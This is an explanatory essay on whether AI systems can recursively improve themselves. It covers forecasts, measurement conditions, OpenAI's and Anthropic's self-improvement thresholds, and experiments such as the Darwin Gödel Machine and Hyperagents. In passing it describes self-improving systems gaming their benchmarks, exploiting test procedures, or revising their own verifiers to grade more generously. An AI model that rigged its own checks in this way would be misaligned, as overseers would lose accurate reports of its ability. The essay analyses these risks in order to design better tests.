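The AI researcher Nathan Lambert reserves the term "recursive self-improvement" for faster-than-exponential growth, and he expects a weaker process. In *Lossy self-improvement*, an early 2026 essay in his newsletter Interconnects, he accepts that models are becoming central to their own development and predicts at least a year of rapid progress. But he thinks friction will reduce the gains from every round of improvement, so that in hindsight the trend will look closer to linear than exponential. He takes the underlying idea from Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, who argued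 that further progress gets harder as science learns more about intelligence, and called this the "complexity brake".

Lambert's main reason is that the research AI can automate is too narrow. Agents are good at improving a single number, such as the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. A leading model has to improve on many measures at once, and a gain on one often damages another. He estimates that the last 1 to 3 percent of performance accounts for more than 90 percent of the difficulty in post-training, the adjustments developers make after a model's main training. He thinks the best researchers are those who can make many ideas work together.

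During Nathan Lambert's doctorate, from 2017 to 2022, there was great excitement about AutoML, a set of methods for automatically finding better model designs and settings, but it never changed his job. His 2025 Interconnects essay, *State of play of AI progress*, also describes how he and his colleagues trained a model called Tülu 3. A small dataset meant to teach the model to follow instructions also improved its mathematics and reasoning. He calls this a lucky find, because no score would have led an optimiser to look for it.

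Lambert also doubts that any company will give agents billions of dollars' worth of compute to use as they like, though an agent can try local improvements on less than a million dollars' worth a day. Research leaders will keep deciding which projects to fund, however good the models get. Lambert doesn't think this slows progress much, but a person giving approval would have to weigh one expensive project against another, which is harder than glancing at a finished result.

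Lambert's 2025 essay responded to *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues in which AI research becomes up to 100 times as fast within a few years. A commenter who thinks a software intelligence explosion is likely replied that the scenario already assumes research is messy. In it, AI that can do all the coding speeds up research only fivefold, and the commenter would have said threefold. AI then needs about five years of progress at the human pace before it can do the whole job, including the untidy work with data and the search for new approaches. The 25-fold speed-up comes only after that. On this view, Lambert's examples are reasons to expect full automation later, but are little evidence of what happens once it arrives.

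This seems right about the logic, but whether AI can acquire the intuition of a few top researchers remains a large open question. Lambert thinks that intuition will be the final bottleneck, and the scenario assumes AI acquires it. Research taste, the skill of choosing which problems and experiments are worth pursuing, is hard to train because its results take so long to appear.

In 2025, one of his supporting arguments was that models had memorised nearly all of human knowledge without making a single discovery. That argument no longer holds after the 2026 results in mathematics. By early 2026 he had narrowed his doubt to whether AI would find a new paradigm on the scale of reasoning models. Solving famous problems does not answer that doubt, because mathematicians had stated those problems long before, while a new paradigm usually begins with someone deciding that a different problem matters.

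### What more agents add

Lambert also doubts that a company can make good use of very large numbers of agents. A researcher gains a lot from running three or four. Some people can keep 30 or 40 busy, but he thinks few could come up with 300 or 400 useful tasks every day. He expects AI managers to have the same trouble. Copies of similar models also tend to propose similar solutions.

He illustrates the limit with Amdahl's law, a formula from computer design. If a share s of a job cannot be divided among workers, then n workers speed the job up by a factor of:

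1 / (s + (1 − s)/n)

If a tenth of a job can't be divided among workers, ten workers finish it 5.3 times as fast as one, and a hundred finish it 9.2 times as fast. No number of workers can make it ten times as fast. This limit only holds while the indivisible part takes as long as before. If AI does that part ten times as fast too, the limit rises to a hundred. AI could speed up the indivisible part if it is planning, which a model can do faster than a person, but not if it is an experiment that has to run for a month.

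Epoch AI's *parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* adds a related limit to the growth model from the previous section, a parameter for how far research can run in parallel. With this parameter, past growth rates are no longer enough to tell whether the loop would explode.

In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, the futurist and science-fiction writer Ramez Naam (2026) concludes from experiments with teams of agents that adding agents mostly increases speed, because they can solve many problems at once. Gains on harder problems shrink quickly as agents are added, and sometimes stop. Naam compares the measured curves with those assumed in forecasts of an intelligence explosion, scaling each curve so that the gain from one agent to ten equals one unit. When he extends the curves to a billion agents, the assumed curves show gains orders of magnitude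 larger than the measured ones.

How much this shows depends on what the axes measure. Suppose a team's score on hard problems rises by one unit with every tenfold increase in agents. A billion agents would then gain nine units. Now suppose research output doubles with every tenfold increase, which is almost exactly what Davidson and Houlden's λ of 0.3 implies. Counted in Naam's way, a billion agents would gain 511 units. Both curves could describe the same agents, even though they look very different. If each extra unit of score let a team do twice as much useful research, nine units would mean 512 times as much research.

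So the comparison also depends on how much research progress a given gain in score represents, which can't be read from the curves alone. A curve that really goes flat would be evidence against an explosion under almost any conversion between the two, and Naam reports signs of flattening in some experiments. He also says that there are fewer experiments than he would like, and a billion agents is a very long extrapolation from them. In 2026, AI solved the Millennium Prize problem on the Navier–Stokes equations for the motion of fluids, and the solution is widely credited to a large swarm of agents. This shows that swarms can contribute to very hard results, but not how far a smaller team would have got.

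Bobadilla-Suarez suggests a way for agents to get past such a ceiling. An agent limited to a fixed set of changes will run into diminishing returns, and picking the best answer from several agents only reaches the best agent's limit sooner. But the agent might make new changes possible without retraining by rewriting the tools, the tests and the way it divides up tasks. Bobadilla-Suarez has proposed an experiment to test this but has not run it. The available data, from 401 software development sessions, show the amount of changed code falling steadily from one saved version to the next. Programmers produced the same pattern before they had AI tools, so the cause might have nothing to do with AI.

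### Diminishing returns in the measured loop

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) estimates that the whole self-improvement loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. He expects AI to improve extremely fast by the standards of other technologies and admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated it. He claims only that present data don't point to a sudden explosion.

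Naam's most striking evidence comes from OpenAI, where token use per researcher rose 124-fold while the number of experiments per researcher rose only 1.6-fold. Each doubling of tokens went with about 7 percent more experiments. OpenAI's models also needed human help on much shorter research tasks than their coding benchmark results had suggested. Anthropic has reported that more powerful AI was key to maintaining the current pace of progress, which Naam takes as a sign that a growing share of AI's help goes into keeping progress from slowing.

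However, the experiment count is a rough measure. Agents can use tokens to design better experiments or analyse the results more carefully, which would not raise the count. The count also cannot rise much if a laboratory's chips are already busy, no matter how many ideas the agents have. That would still hinder self-improvement on fixed compute, but it would suggest a shortage of compute rather than weak AI researchers.

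Naam's estimate looks far more pessimistic than that of Cunningham and colleagues, who put the loop at a little over half the strength it needs. Most of the difference may come from differing self-reports of how much AI has raised productivity. Cunningham and colleagues used the gain that Anthropic's staff reported. With the smaller gains from METR's survey, the loop would be about four to eight times too weak, close to Naam's estimate. Better measurement of productivity inside the laboratories could resolve much of this disagreement.

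Naam argued in September that there was no sign of AI progress accelerating. Smith's November 2026 article reports that METR then examined Anthropic's internal data and found that progress at the company had sped up in late 2025 for reasons other than faster growth in training compute. METR guessed that AI was responsible for around 80 percent of the current acceleration. Smith warns that the report uses Anthropic's own measure of capability and data that outsiders cannot see, but the case can no longer safely rely on there being no sign of acceleration.

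The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, whom Smith also summarises, make a version of the argument that is compatible with this finding. They agree that progress has accelerated, but they find that each unit of progress has required more research spending than the last. Acceleration that depended on a growing budget is little evidence of how a loop with fixed compute would progress.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* also offers a theoretical reply to the worry about diminishing returns. It models an economy in which research in one sector makes research in others more productive. Automation can offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas because advances in different fields feed into one another and because higher output pays for more research. The funding effect needs money and hardware to grow, so it is better support for an explosion across the economy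 than for one inside a data centre with a fixed number of chips.

### Feedback from the world

In *The Goodhart Singularity*, published in May, Reed (2026) accepts that AI may soon automate AI research, but thinks many people are wrong to expect everything else to follow quickly. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* describes one version of that expectation, the premise that human-level AIs would lead in under a year to what Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei calls a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Reed's title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

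Reed argues that AI systems become good at what they get to practise. They have enormous amounts of coding material because programmers have published their actual work. For most other jobs, the internet contains only descriptions and advice. Training a model on these is like training a chess program on commentary instead of games. For example, there is no public archive showing each step of how thousands of companies negotiated their funding rounds, along with the results.

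Reed argues that learning from far fewer examples, which people often expect of future AI, can't help where there are no relevant examples. He isn't convinced by simulation either, because someone has to know whether the simulation is accurate. He notes that even in coding, the easiest case, human maintainers would reject almost half of the submissions that automatic graders accept on SWE-Bench, a test in which models fix problems in real software projects. An AI system in a closed data centre could raise its scores for a year before its first customers found that it had been trained for the wrong thing.

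Reed also argues, more tentatively, for a deeper reason that he traces to the economist Friedrich Hayek, which is that some information doesn't exist until people act. Nobody can look up how buyers will respond to a product that nobody has sold, and the buyers may not know themselves. Reed compares this to *Twilight Imperium*, a twelve-hour board game. He spends weeks preparing for it, but the other players have usually ruined his plan about five minutes in.

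This argument still allows for a fast loop within AI research, but the loop would produce systems that are excellent at coding and AI research and much less capable elsewhere until companies deploy them throughout the economy and collect what they learn. Progress would then depend on how quickly customers adopt the systems and agree to share their data.

Reed had counted Patel as an ally because Patel had also written about the need for wide deployment. But by November 2026 Patel expected superintelligence by 2030. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) argues that researchers do have general goals to pursue. For example, they could measure how fast a system masters a video game it has never seen, or how quickly a system that has read nothing written after 1700 works out general relativity. He also points out that improvements in learning methods tend to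 spread to other tasks. Researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, to translate text, but it also worked for writing and images. They first developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple coding problems.

Reed and Patel both rely on the finding that better data has contributed more to recent progress than better algorithms. Reed sees it as evidence that AI companies depend on material from outside. Patel and Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, compared public datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2026. They found that data explained more of the improvement in pretraining, but that the data had improved mainly because researchers got better at filtering it and generating synthetic text. That work requires skill in machine learning but no expertise in law or medicine, so AI researchers might be able to automate it.

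Patel's evidence is good for subjects that people have already written about at length. Filtering cannot recover records that were never collected, so Reed's point still holds for work that leaves few records. Patel himself says that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but can't edit his videos. He expects an automated laboratory to fix such gaps by finding better ways to learn. Reed answers that the laboratory could not identify the best learning method without a wide range of real problems to test methods on. A system that trained only inside a laboratory and then learned unfamiliar jobs as quickly as a person does would be strong evidence against Reed.

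Experiments are another kind of contact with the world, and they take time. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, models a researcher choosing which idea to test next. With probability β the researcher picks the best available idea, and otherwise picks at random. If a fraction r of the ideas are productive, the chance of picking a productive one is:

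β + (1 − β) × r

If one idea in ten is productive, a researcher whose skill at choosing ideas (β) is 0.1 picks a productive one 19 percent of the time. A researcher with a β of 0.9 does so 91 percent of the time and is therefore 4.8 times as fast. As productive ideas get rarer, this advantage approaches but never exceeds nine, the ratio of the two β values. Greater intelligence improves the choice of tests but does not shorten them. In Luuk's simulations, even a researcher who chose perfectly needed 902 units of time when tests were slow, compared with 9.4 when they were a hundred times faster.

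Requiring human approval had a similar effect. When ten of the hundred possible discoveries also needed outside approval, the smarter researcher's advantage in the fast version fell from 8.6 times to 2.8 times, because waiting for approval causes a proportionally larger delay for a researcher who wastes little time.

The ceiling of nine follows from Luuk's assumption that the smarter researcher chooses from the same kinds of tests and runs them at the same speed. A better scientist might also design a more informative test or notice that an old result makes a new one unnecessary. Luuk accepts that testing can be very fast in purely digital fields, and AI research partly fits that description. A small trial may take an hour, but a full training run takes months, so his argument applies mainly to large runs.

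### Philosophical objections

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (*Philosophical Studies*, 2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that the idea of AI systems quickly making themselves far more intelligent than people rests on implausible assumptions about growth. He points to three obstacles: ideas get harder to find as a field matures, one slow step can hold back a process whose other steps have all become fast, and physical resources are limited. Thorstad thinks anyone who expects growth to accelerate despite these obstacles needs strong evidence, which in his view the philosophers David Chalmers and Nick Bostrom do not provide in their defences of the idea.

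Diminishing returns don't refute the hypothesis by themselves, because the growth models already include the rising difficulty of ideas and still allow progress to accelerate. Thorstad also wrote before laboratories had much of a self-improvement loop to measure. Now that measurements are available, their size matters more than who carries the burden of proof. His point about slow steps has held up better, and Luuk's slow experiments and Lambert's overworked research leaders are both examples of it.

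In a video clip from autumn 2026, Anandi Hattiangadi, a philosopher at the Institute for Future Studies in Stockholm, called the claim that AI is likely to become smarter than people by 2030 completely baseless. She argued that nobody knows how to build something smarter than us, or they would already have done it, so nobody can specify the operations by which a machine would build it.

Her colleague Olle Häggström thinks this argument proves too much. In *Against radical skepticism about future technologies* (2026), he compares it with a passage by the writer Nassim Nicholas Taleb, in which a Stone Age forecaster cannot predict the wheel without already knowing how to build one. By that reasoning, nobody could expect an invention before it was made. Hattiangadi's argument fits the research loop especially badly, because the loop tries many changes and keeps those that score better, rather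 than starting from a finished design. AI developers trained today's language models in much the same way, without being able to specify the operations inside them. Her objection holds only for timing. Without a list of the missing steps, a forecaster cannot count them, so any confident date, early or late, is hard to justify.

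## What evidence would show that it can be done

Most of the evidence comes from years in which computing power, research staff and AI systems all grew together, so it can't show what a self-improvement loop would do by itself. A direct test would run the loop for several generations on a fixed amount of compute and check whether later generations improve the system at least as fast as earlier ones. To be convincing, the experiment would also have to rule out less interesting processes that could produce similar results.

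### What improves, and who drives it

"The system improved itself" can describe anything from a corrected essay to a better way of doing research. In a survey from November 2026, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves, Who Drives It*, sort existing systems by what changes and by where the feedback comes from. Five things can change:

- The output, when a system revises its answer to the current task and carries nothing over to the next.
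- The model, when training changes its weights.
- The harness, which is the controller together with the stored notes, skills and tools around the model.
- The environment, meaning the tasks and conditions in which the system practises.
- The improver, which is the mechanism that proposes, tests, selects and applies changes.

Feedback can come from people, direct results such as a failed test, or another AI model's judgement. In the most automated systems, the method of judging also changes with experience. Any of these sources can guide a change to any of the five targets.

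Liu and colleagues arrange the research into seven milestones: refining outputs, training models, evolving harnesses, generating environments, automating feedback, letting agent and environment develop together, and recursive self-improvement. They write one round of improvement as:

X(k+1) = I(k) applied to X(k), using feedback Φ(k)

Here X is whatever changes, k is the round number, and I is the improver. If I stays the same, the process is ordinary optimisation, however many rounds it runs and however good X becomes. At the seventh milestone, I changes too, and the new version produces the later rounds.

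A system that is better at its tasks isn't necessarily better at improving itself, even if the same model does both. Liu and colleagues cite work in which an agent's current score poorly predicted how well its descendants performed.

### Conditions for a convincing test

A laboratory can easily exceed a fixed compute limit by accident. If it counts only its training runs, it leaves out the compute used by small experiments, the agents that planned them and the models that scored them. A report that ignored the compute used to run the system could present a rise from 10 to 90 percent success as a ninefold gain in ability, when the only change was that the system made 22 attempts, as in the earlier example. The loop also benefits from uncounted training runs if it trains on text written by a larger model, or if someone swaps in a newer base model halfway through. Even a careful comparison can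 miss some compute. Liu and colleagues point out that two improvers allowed the same number of candidates may use very different amounts of compute to run and check them.

The gains also have to appear on tasks the loop wasn't optimising for, because luck alone can make a system look better on the tasks it was. Suppose a system tries 100 changes, none of which helps, and random error gives each score a standard deviation of 2.5 points. The best of the 100 scores will on average be about 6.3 points too high. A loop that keeps the highest-scoring change will therefore seem to improve every round even if the system stays the same. The loop can also find changes that do raise scores reliably, but only on its own benchmark.

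Testing the system on new questions of the same kind only partly shows whether it has improved, because a shortcut that exploits the testing procedure can still work on them. The final tasks should differ in format and scoring, and someone outside the self-improvement loop should hold them. If the system can revise its own verifier, the test also needs a fixed outside standard, or the system could raise its scores by grading more generously.

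A single generation of self-improvement proves little because some improvements work only once. For example, a model that gains a way to run its own code will fix many errors it couldn't detect before, but that gain can't be repeated. Several generations would show whether the gains continue after the obvious changes to the tools have been made. Researchers could also run the original model with the final tools to see how much of the gain came from the tools.

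Even a fixed search procedure can produce several good generations if there are many improvements to find. To test whether the improver itself got better, researchers can save the system partway through a run and continue from that point twice on the same budget, once with the original improver and once with the revised one. Liu and colleagues describe two such comparisons, of which one favoured the revised improver and the other was inconclusive. In a related measure, improvement@k, an improver starts from a standard agent and is allowed a fixed number of candidates. The result is how much better its best candidate does on a test than the starting agent.

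Progress may still slow even if a system gets better at improving itself, because new ideas can get harder to find faster than the system improves. The test must therefore also show that later rounds of improvement take no longer than earlier ones and produce gains that are at least as large.

Researchers should record every human contribution, including work done before the loop starts. People choose the tasks, write the scoring rules, restart crashed runs and decide which runs to publish. A researcher who rejects a proposal and adds "try the data instead" has supplied a research direction, and without a log, readers would credit the system with that idea. Labels can also hide human help. Liu and colleagues class feedback as coming from AI when an AI judge applies a scoring guide that people wrote, though much of the judgement comes from the people who wrote the guide.

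Finally, the gain has to hold with more compute. Researchers can test this by comparing the first and last versions again with ten and a hundred times the compute, which would expose methods that only correct a weakness of small models. These large runs have to stay outside the loop, because using their results in it would break the rule of fixed compute.

### Two invented results

Suppose two laboratories each run a loop for five generations. They measure a gain as the factor by which a new version cuts the compute needed to match the previous version on untouched tasks. The loop that passes the test has 1,000 chips throughout:

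| Generation | Days on 1,000 chips | Gain on untouched tasks | Gain per 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 1.20 times | 20% |
| 2 | 29 | 1.21 times | 22% |
| 3 | 28 | 1.22 times | 24% |
| 4 | 27 | 1.23 times | 26% |
| 5 | 26 | 1.24 times | 28% |

After 140 days the system is 2.7 times as efficient as at the start. The researchers then repeat the fifth generation with the original improver, which raises efficiency by a factor of only 1.08 in the same 26 days. Ideas have become harder to find, and the revised improver has more than made up for it. According to the log, humans made one accept-or-reject decision per generation and gave no advice. At a hundred times the compute, the last version is still about 2.7 times as efficient as the first.

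The second laboratory has more impressive numbers to announce. Each of its generations takes 30 days:

| Generation | Chips used | Gain on its own benchmark | Gain on untouched tasks | Hours of human advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1.30 times | 1.25 times | 2 |
| 2 | 1,200 | 1.35 times | 1.12 times | 5 |
| 3 | 1,500 | 1.40 times | 1.06 times | 9 |
| 4 | 1,900 | 1.45 times | 1.03 times | 14 |
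| 5 | 2,400 | 1.50 times | 1.02 times | 20 |

This laboratory could truthfully report a 5.3-fold improvement on its benchmark, with a larger gain in every generation. On untouched tasks the total improvement was 1.56-fold, and most of that came in the first generation, when the system got better tools. By the end it was using 2.4 times as many chips and ten times as much advice for a 2 percent gain. Judged on the benchmark alone, this would look like the stronger of the two results.

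Measurements would have to be precise to detect even the passing result. Its numbers imply about the same acceleration as the fast projection by Chan and colleagues, but over five generations that is only a rise from 20 to 28 percent a month. If each monthly figure had a standard error of three points, the trend would be barely distinguishable from chance. The whole experiment would need repeating, because five figures that differed only by chance would come out in rising order once in 120 tries, and with enough laboratories running loops, one of them would get that result by luck.

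A loop that gained exactly 20 percent every 30 days would also be an important result. It would show that self-improvement can sustain itself on fixed compute, but not that it leads to an intelligence explosion. Results from five generations, however good, can't show how the fiftieth would perform.

### Smaller experiments

Researchers can learn a lot without running the whole loop. An early forum post, *Evidence on recursive self-improvement from current ML*, suggested measuring what is probably the simplest form of self-improvement. A language model writes answers with extra help, such as reasoning step by step or criticising its own drafts, then trains on those answers and repeats the process. The gain in each round would give a small-scale estimate of k, the number that Yudkowsky borrowed from nuclear reactors. The author knew of no such measurements at the time and guessed, with 65 percent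 confidence, that the gains would generally diminish. The post also suggested that if the gains are as steady across model sizes as other scaling trends have been, researchers could use small, harmless models to predict what larger ones would do.

Some researchers who estimate r, the returns to research effort, have proposed three kinds of experiment because they distrust their own data, which give only an average rate of software progress.

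One experiment would isolate the role of data. Existing estimates rely on statistics from published papers, in which many things changed at once. Researchers could instead train four models with the same compute, one for each pairing of old or new algorithms with old or new data. Those who proposed this experiment said they might consider a software intelligence explosion less likely if most progress turned out to come from better data. But that inference is weaker if, as Patel argues, AI could automate much of the work of improving data. A useful experiment would therefore distinguish newly collected data from better-processed old data.

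Another would give researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and compare how much each of them discovers. Laboratories probably give more compute to their best people, so ordinary records mix up the effect of compute with the effect of talent. The number to measure is an exponent, ε, defined so that doubling a researcher's compute multiplies their output by 2^ε. In a standard economic model, keeping compute fixed while the AI workforce grows changes the returns to research effort to:

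r on fixed compute = (1 − ε) × r

The proposers put ε at about two thirds, based on the share of research money that companies spend on compute. That value divides every estimate of r by three and puts all of them below 1, so the loop would slow down. If ε were one third, an r of 1.9 would fall only to about 1.3, and the loop would still accelerate. A randomised trial could distinguish these cases fairly easily, because doubling a budget would raise output by 59 percent if ε were two thirds and by 26 percent if it were one third. The spending share is a weak substitute for such a trial because it equals ε only if markets are competitive.

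The third kind of evidence is a scaling study, which would test whether algorithms that perform best in small runs also perform best in large ones. If they usually do, a laboratory can find improvements with little compute, and ε matters less. But testing an idea at the scale of a leading model takes as much compute as training one, and few organisations have that much.

The proposers don't expect these experiments to settle the question, since even a precise estimate can be used in the wrong model. One commenter on the proposal doubted that it would add much to the data from ordinary machine learning research. The commenter would rather study what keeps AI from automating real research tasks, such as its need for many examples or its inability to keep learning during a job. Progress on those barriers would help show when AI could do all the research, but not what happens to the pace of discovery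 afterwards, which the experiments with randomised budgets come closer to measuring.

### The companies' thresholds

OpenAI and Anthropic have each written down how much self-improvement would call for stronger precautions. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. Critical means "fully automated AI R&D". A model reaches it by being a superhuman research scientist, or by producing a full generation of improvement, like the step from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024 and keeping up that pace for several months. OpenAI would then halt further development until it had specified safeguards and security controls good enough for that level.

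Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also describes two developments, either of which would count as evidence. The first is that the company's models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which it defines as within a factor of five. The second is that the pace of progress in overall AI capabilities doubles, plausibly in large part because AI has automated research. The new pace must be double both what Anthropic would otherwise expect and the fastest it saw over at least three model generations without much help from AI, and progress must seem likely to accelerate further.

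Both texts appear to be current. Anthropic (2026) still listed the July version of its policy as the latest on 2 December. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced in August that the company would revise its framework, but OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still used the existing thresholds on 1 September.

The two companies' speed tests have different requirements:

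| | OpenAI, Critical level | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Five times as fast as in 2024 | Twice the earlier rate |
| Evidence | The model has caused the speed-up | Observed or expected |
| Duration | Several months | No minimum for the faster period |
| Continued acceleration | Not required | Must seem likely |
| Compute | May grow | May grow |

For years, Anthropic has measured progress in a way that includes hardware. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* quotes an earlier version of the threshold, which would be met if the effective training compute of the world's most capable model grew as much in one year as it had in an average two years between 2018 and 2024. When readers asked whether "doubling" might refer to researchers' productivity, Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that the word referred to the rate of progress in overall capabilities.

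The current policy has a numerical example. If compute and algorithmic efficiency each normally grow threefold in a given period, effective compute grows ninefold. Twice the normal progress would then be about 81-fold growth, because two ninefold steps multiply to 81. The same arithmetic shows what happens when compute stops growing:

| Growth in compute | Growth in algorithmic efficiency | Growth in effective compute | Pace compared with normal |
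|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3 times | 9 times | Normal |
| 3 times | 27 times | 81 times | Double |
| None | 9 times | 9 times | Normal |
| None | 81 times | 81 times | Double |

A loop on fixed compute could double the pace of algorithmic progress, from threefold to ninefold, and Anthropic's measure would show no acceleration. To meet the threshold, algorithms would have to improve at four times their normal pace. A company whose compute kept growing could meet it at three times the normal algorithmic pace, even if its researchers could not have found those improvements without the additional chips. Anthropic asks whether automation, rather than more compute, caused the doubling, which is a different question from whether progress would have continued without more compute.

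OpenAI's speed test has a similar gap. A laboratory with a rapidly growing supply of chips could reach a fivefold speed-up and sustain it for months. This would meet the Critical threshold even if each improvement was harder to find than the last and the loop would have slowed on fixed compute.

Leaving out fixed compute makes sense for the companies' purposes, because fast progress leaves less time for precautions whether it comes from better ideas or more chips. But if a company crossed either threshold, that would be little evidence of whether a loop can sustain itself on fixed compute. To provide that evidence, the company would also have to publish how much compute its research used in each period, or run a smaller loop under the conditions above.

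Outsiders would also need a way to check the claim. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that OpenAI decides for itself whether it has crossed its threshold and never defines "superhuman research-scientist". According to the published assessment of GPT-5.5, outside groups tested the model for biological and cyber risks but not for self-improvement. Anthropic's threshold is even harder for outsiders to check, because the company can meet it through a forecast. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes a November filing in which Anthropic declared the threshold met based on what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

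## Experiments in which AI systems improve themselves or their training methods

No published experiment meets every condition for a convincing test, but researchers have built working versions of most parts of the self-improvement loop. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wen, 2026), a September survey of the field, concluded that systems can keep useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing further improvements. It found no study that establishes reliably accelerating self-improvement.

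The experiments differ mainly in what the system can change. Some systems rewrite the software around a model without changing the model itself. Others train a model on its own answers or improve the code that trains new models.

### Programs that rewrite the tools around a fixed model

An early example is the Self-Taught Optimizer, or STOP. It begins with a short program, the seed improver, which takes a piece of code and a scoring rule and prompts a language model for better versions of the code. Because the improver is also a piece of code, it can work on itself. In *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)* (2023), the improver after t rounds is:

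I(t) = I(t−1) applied to its own code, using û and L

The language model stays the same throughout the experiment. Each improver, a program that improves other programs, is scored by how much better it makes the solutions to ordinary tasks, on the assumption that a program good at improving others will probably be good at improving itself. The model made useful changes less often when it saw only an English description of the scoring rule instead of the rule's source code.

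Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, built a similar loop around a full coding agent. It relies on benchmark scores instead of the formal proofs that Schmidhuber's Gödel machine required. Each round has four steps:

1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring.
2. The parent reads the logs of its own test results, proposes one new feature and writes it into its own code, which produces a new agent.
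3. The new agent attempts 10 coding tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more, and the most promising agents go on to 200.
4. Every new agent that still works joins the archive, even if it scored worse than its parent.

Keeping agents that scored below their parents turned out to be useful, because two of them, from rounds 4 and 56, were ancestors of the best final agent. A system that kept only improvements would have dropped both.

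After 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the best agent solved 50 percent of tasks on SWE-bench, up from 20 percent. The underlying model was Claude 3.5 Sonnet throughout. The first agent could only view or replace whole files, and the loop added tools for viewing part of a file and replacing a single piece of text. It also added a routine that makes several attempts at a task and uses a second model to choose among them. Some of the gain probably came from the extra inference compute used by these attempts rather than from better tools.

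Some of the measured gain can also be luck. On a second benchmark, Polyglot, the loop used a sample of 50 tasks to choose the winning agent, and the score on those tasks rose from 14 to 38 percent. On the full benchmark, which included tasks the loop had not used, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent, a gain almost a third smaller. The sample was not easier for the starting agent, which scored about the same on both.

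The rest of the gain was real and fairly general. When the researchers replaced the model with the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the starting agent solved 19 percent of SWE-bench tasks and the evolved one solved 59.5 percent. The agent evolved on SWE-bench also scored 28.9 percent on Polyglot, twice the starting agent's score. The agent evolved on Polyglot improved less on SWE-bench, scoring 24.5 percent compared with the starting agent's 20 percent.

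Zhang, Hu and colleagues also ran a version in which the original agent made all the changes. It improved quickly at first and then levelled off, while the full system kept improving. This is evidence that the better agents also made better changes. But the researchers stopped at 80 rounds, so they don't know whether the gains would have continued. The system could not change the rules for choosing parents and maintaining the archive.

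### Making the improver editable

The Darwin Gödel Machine also used a fixed, human-written procedure to turn test results into an instruction about what to change next. That worked because the task was coding, and self-modification is coding too. An agent that got better at writing poetry would not necessarily get better at editing its own program.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, moved this procedure into the code that the system can rewrite. They tried it on two jobs other than coding. In one, the agent read AI research papers and predicted whether a conference had accepted them. In the other, it wrote the reward function for a simulated four-legged robot, which is the formula that tells the robot's training program what counts as success. Each method had 100 rounds, and the researchers repeated every experiment five times. These are the median scores on test tasks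 that the loop had not used:

| System | Paper decisions | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.00 | 0.060 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.00 | 0.000 |
| The same, adapted to each job by hand | 0.59 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents with a fixed improver | 0.00 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents | 0.71 | 0.372 |

The starting agent scored zero on paper decisions because it gave its answers in the wrong format. Part of the early progress was therefore just learning the right format, which makes the improvement look larger than it was. The system scored higher than the hand-adapted version, but the difference was not statistically significant. Still, it reached about the same level without anyone adapting it, and the version with a fixed improver did significantly worse.

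The more important test was whether the improvers would be useful for a new job. The researchers took improvers that had evolved on tasks involving papers and robots, stopped them from changing further, and gave them 50 rounds to produce an agent that grades solutions to mathematical olympiad problems. Improvers from Hyperagents achieved large gains, while those from the hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine achieved little or nothing. The Hyperagents improvers had developed a memory that lasted between rounds and a way of tracking which changes had helped, both useful for any job.

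This is some of the most direct evidence that a system has become better at improving, but it comes from a low starting point. Also, the first grading agent scored zero because of its output format, so an improver that had already solved that problem elsewhere had a head start. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues say their results do not yet establish self-accelerating improvement, because the model, tasks and evaluation method stayed fixed.

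### Longer runs and the cost of noise

In July 2026 the start-up Weco announced AIDE², in which one agent rewrites another agent that runs machine learning experiments. The technology site Noqta describes a run of 100 rounds over eight days. Claude Opus 4.7 proposed the changes, and the agent being rewritten used the much smaller Gemini 3 Flash to fit more trials into a fixed dollar budget. The system rejected about 90 percent of the proposals and produced seven successively better versions. On tests outside the loop, the best ones beat a version that Weco's engineers had worked on for two years.

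Nobody has shown that the improved versions are better at improving an agent, according to Huxiu's *AI是如何一步步学着改进自己的？* (2026), a Chinese overview of the field. The agent that made the changes was the same in round 100 as in round 1. By Liu and colleagues' definition, that makes the run ordinary optimisation, even though it optimised a research agent. Weco itself claims only the lowest of three levels of recursive self-improvement.

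Huxiu's *递归自我改进* (2026) reports that another 2026 system, ELITE, raised its score on SWE-bench Pro, a harder version of SWE-bench, from 60 to 85.6 percent by revising only the software around its model. Many such self-improvement loops never get started, however, and Ren's November study, *The Resolution Hypothesis* (2026), offers an explanation. It compared seven methods on six models, using more than ten million model calls. The systems proposed helpful changes, but their selection step was no better than chance at telling these from harmful ones. As a result, they kept errors along with improvements, and the errors accumulated.

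If an agent solves 38 percent of tasks, its score on a 50-task test has a standard error of about seven percentage points, so a two-point improvement can't be distinguished from noise. Reducing the standard error to one point takes about 2,400 tasks, which the system has to run again for every candidate change. Huxiu cites a measurement in which checking accounted for 75 to 94 percent of the cost of self-improvement. With fixed compute, testing each change more accurately therefore means testing fewer changes.

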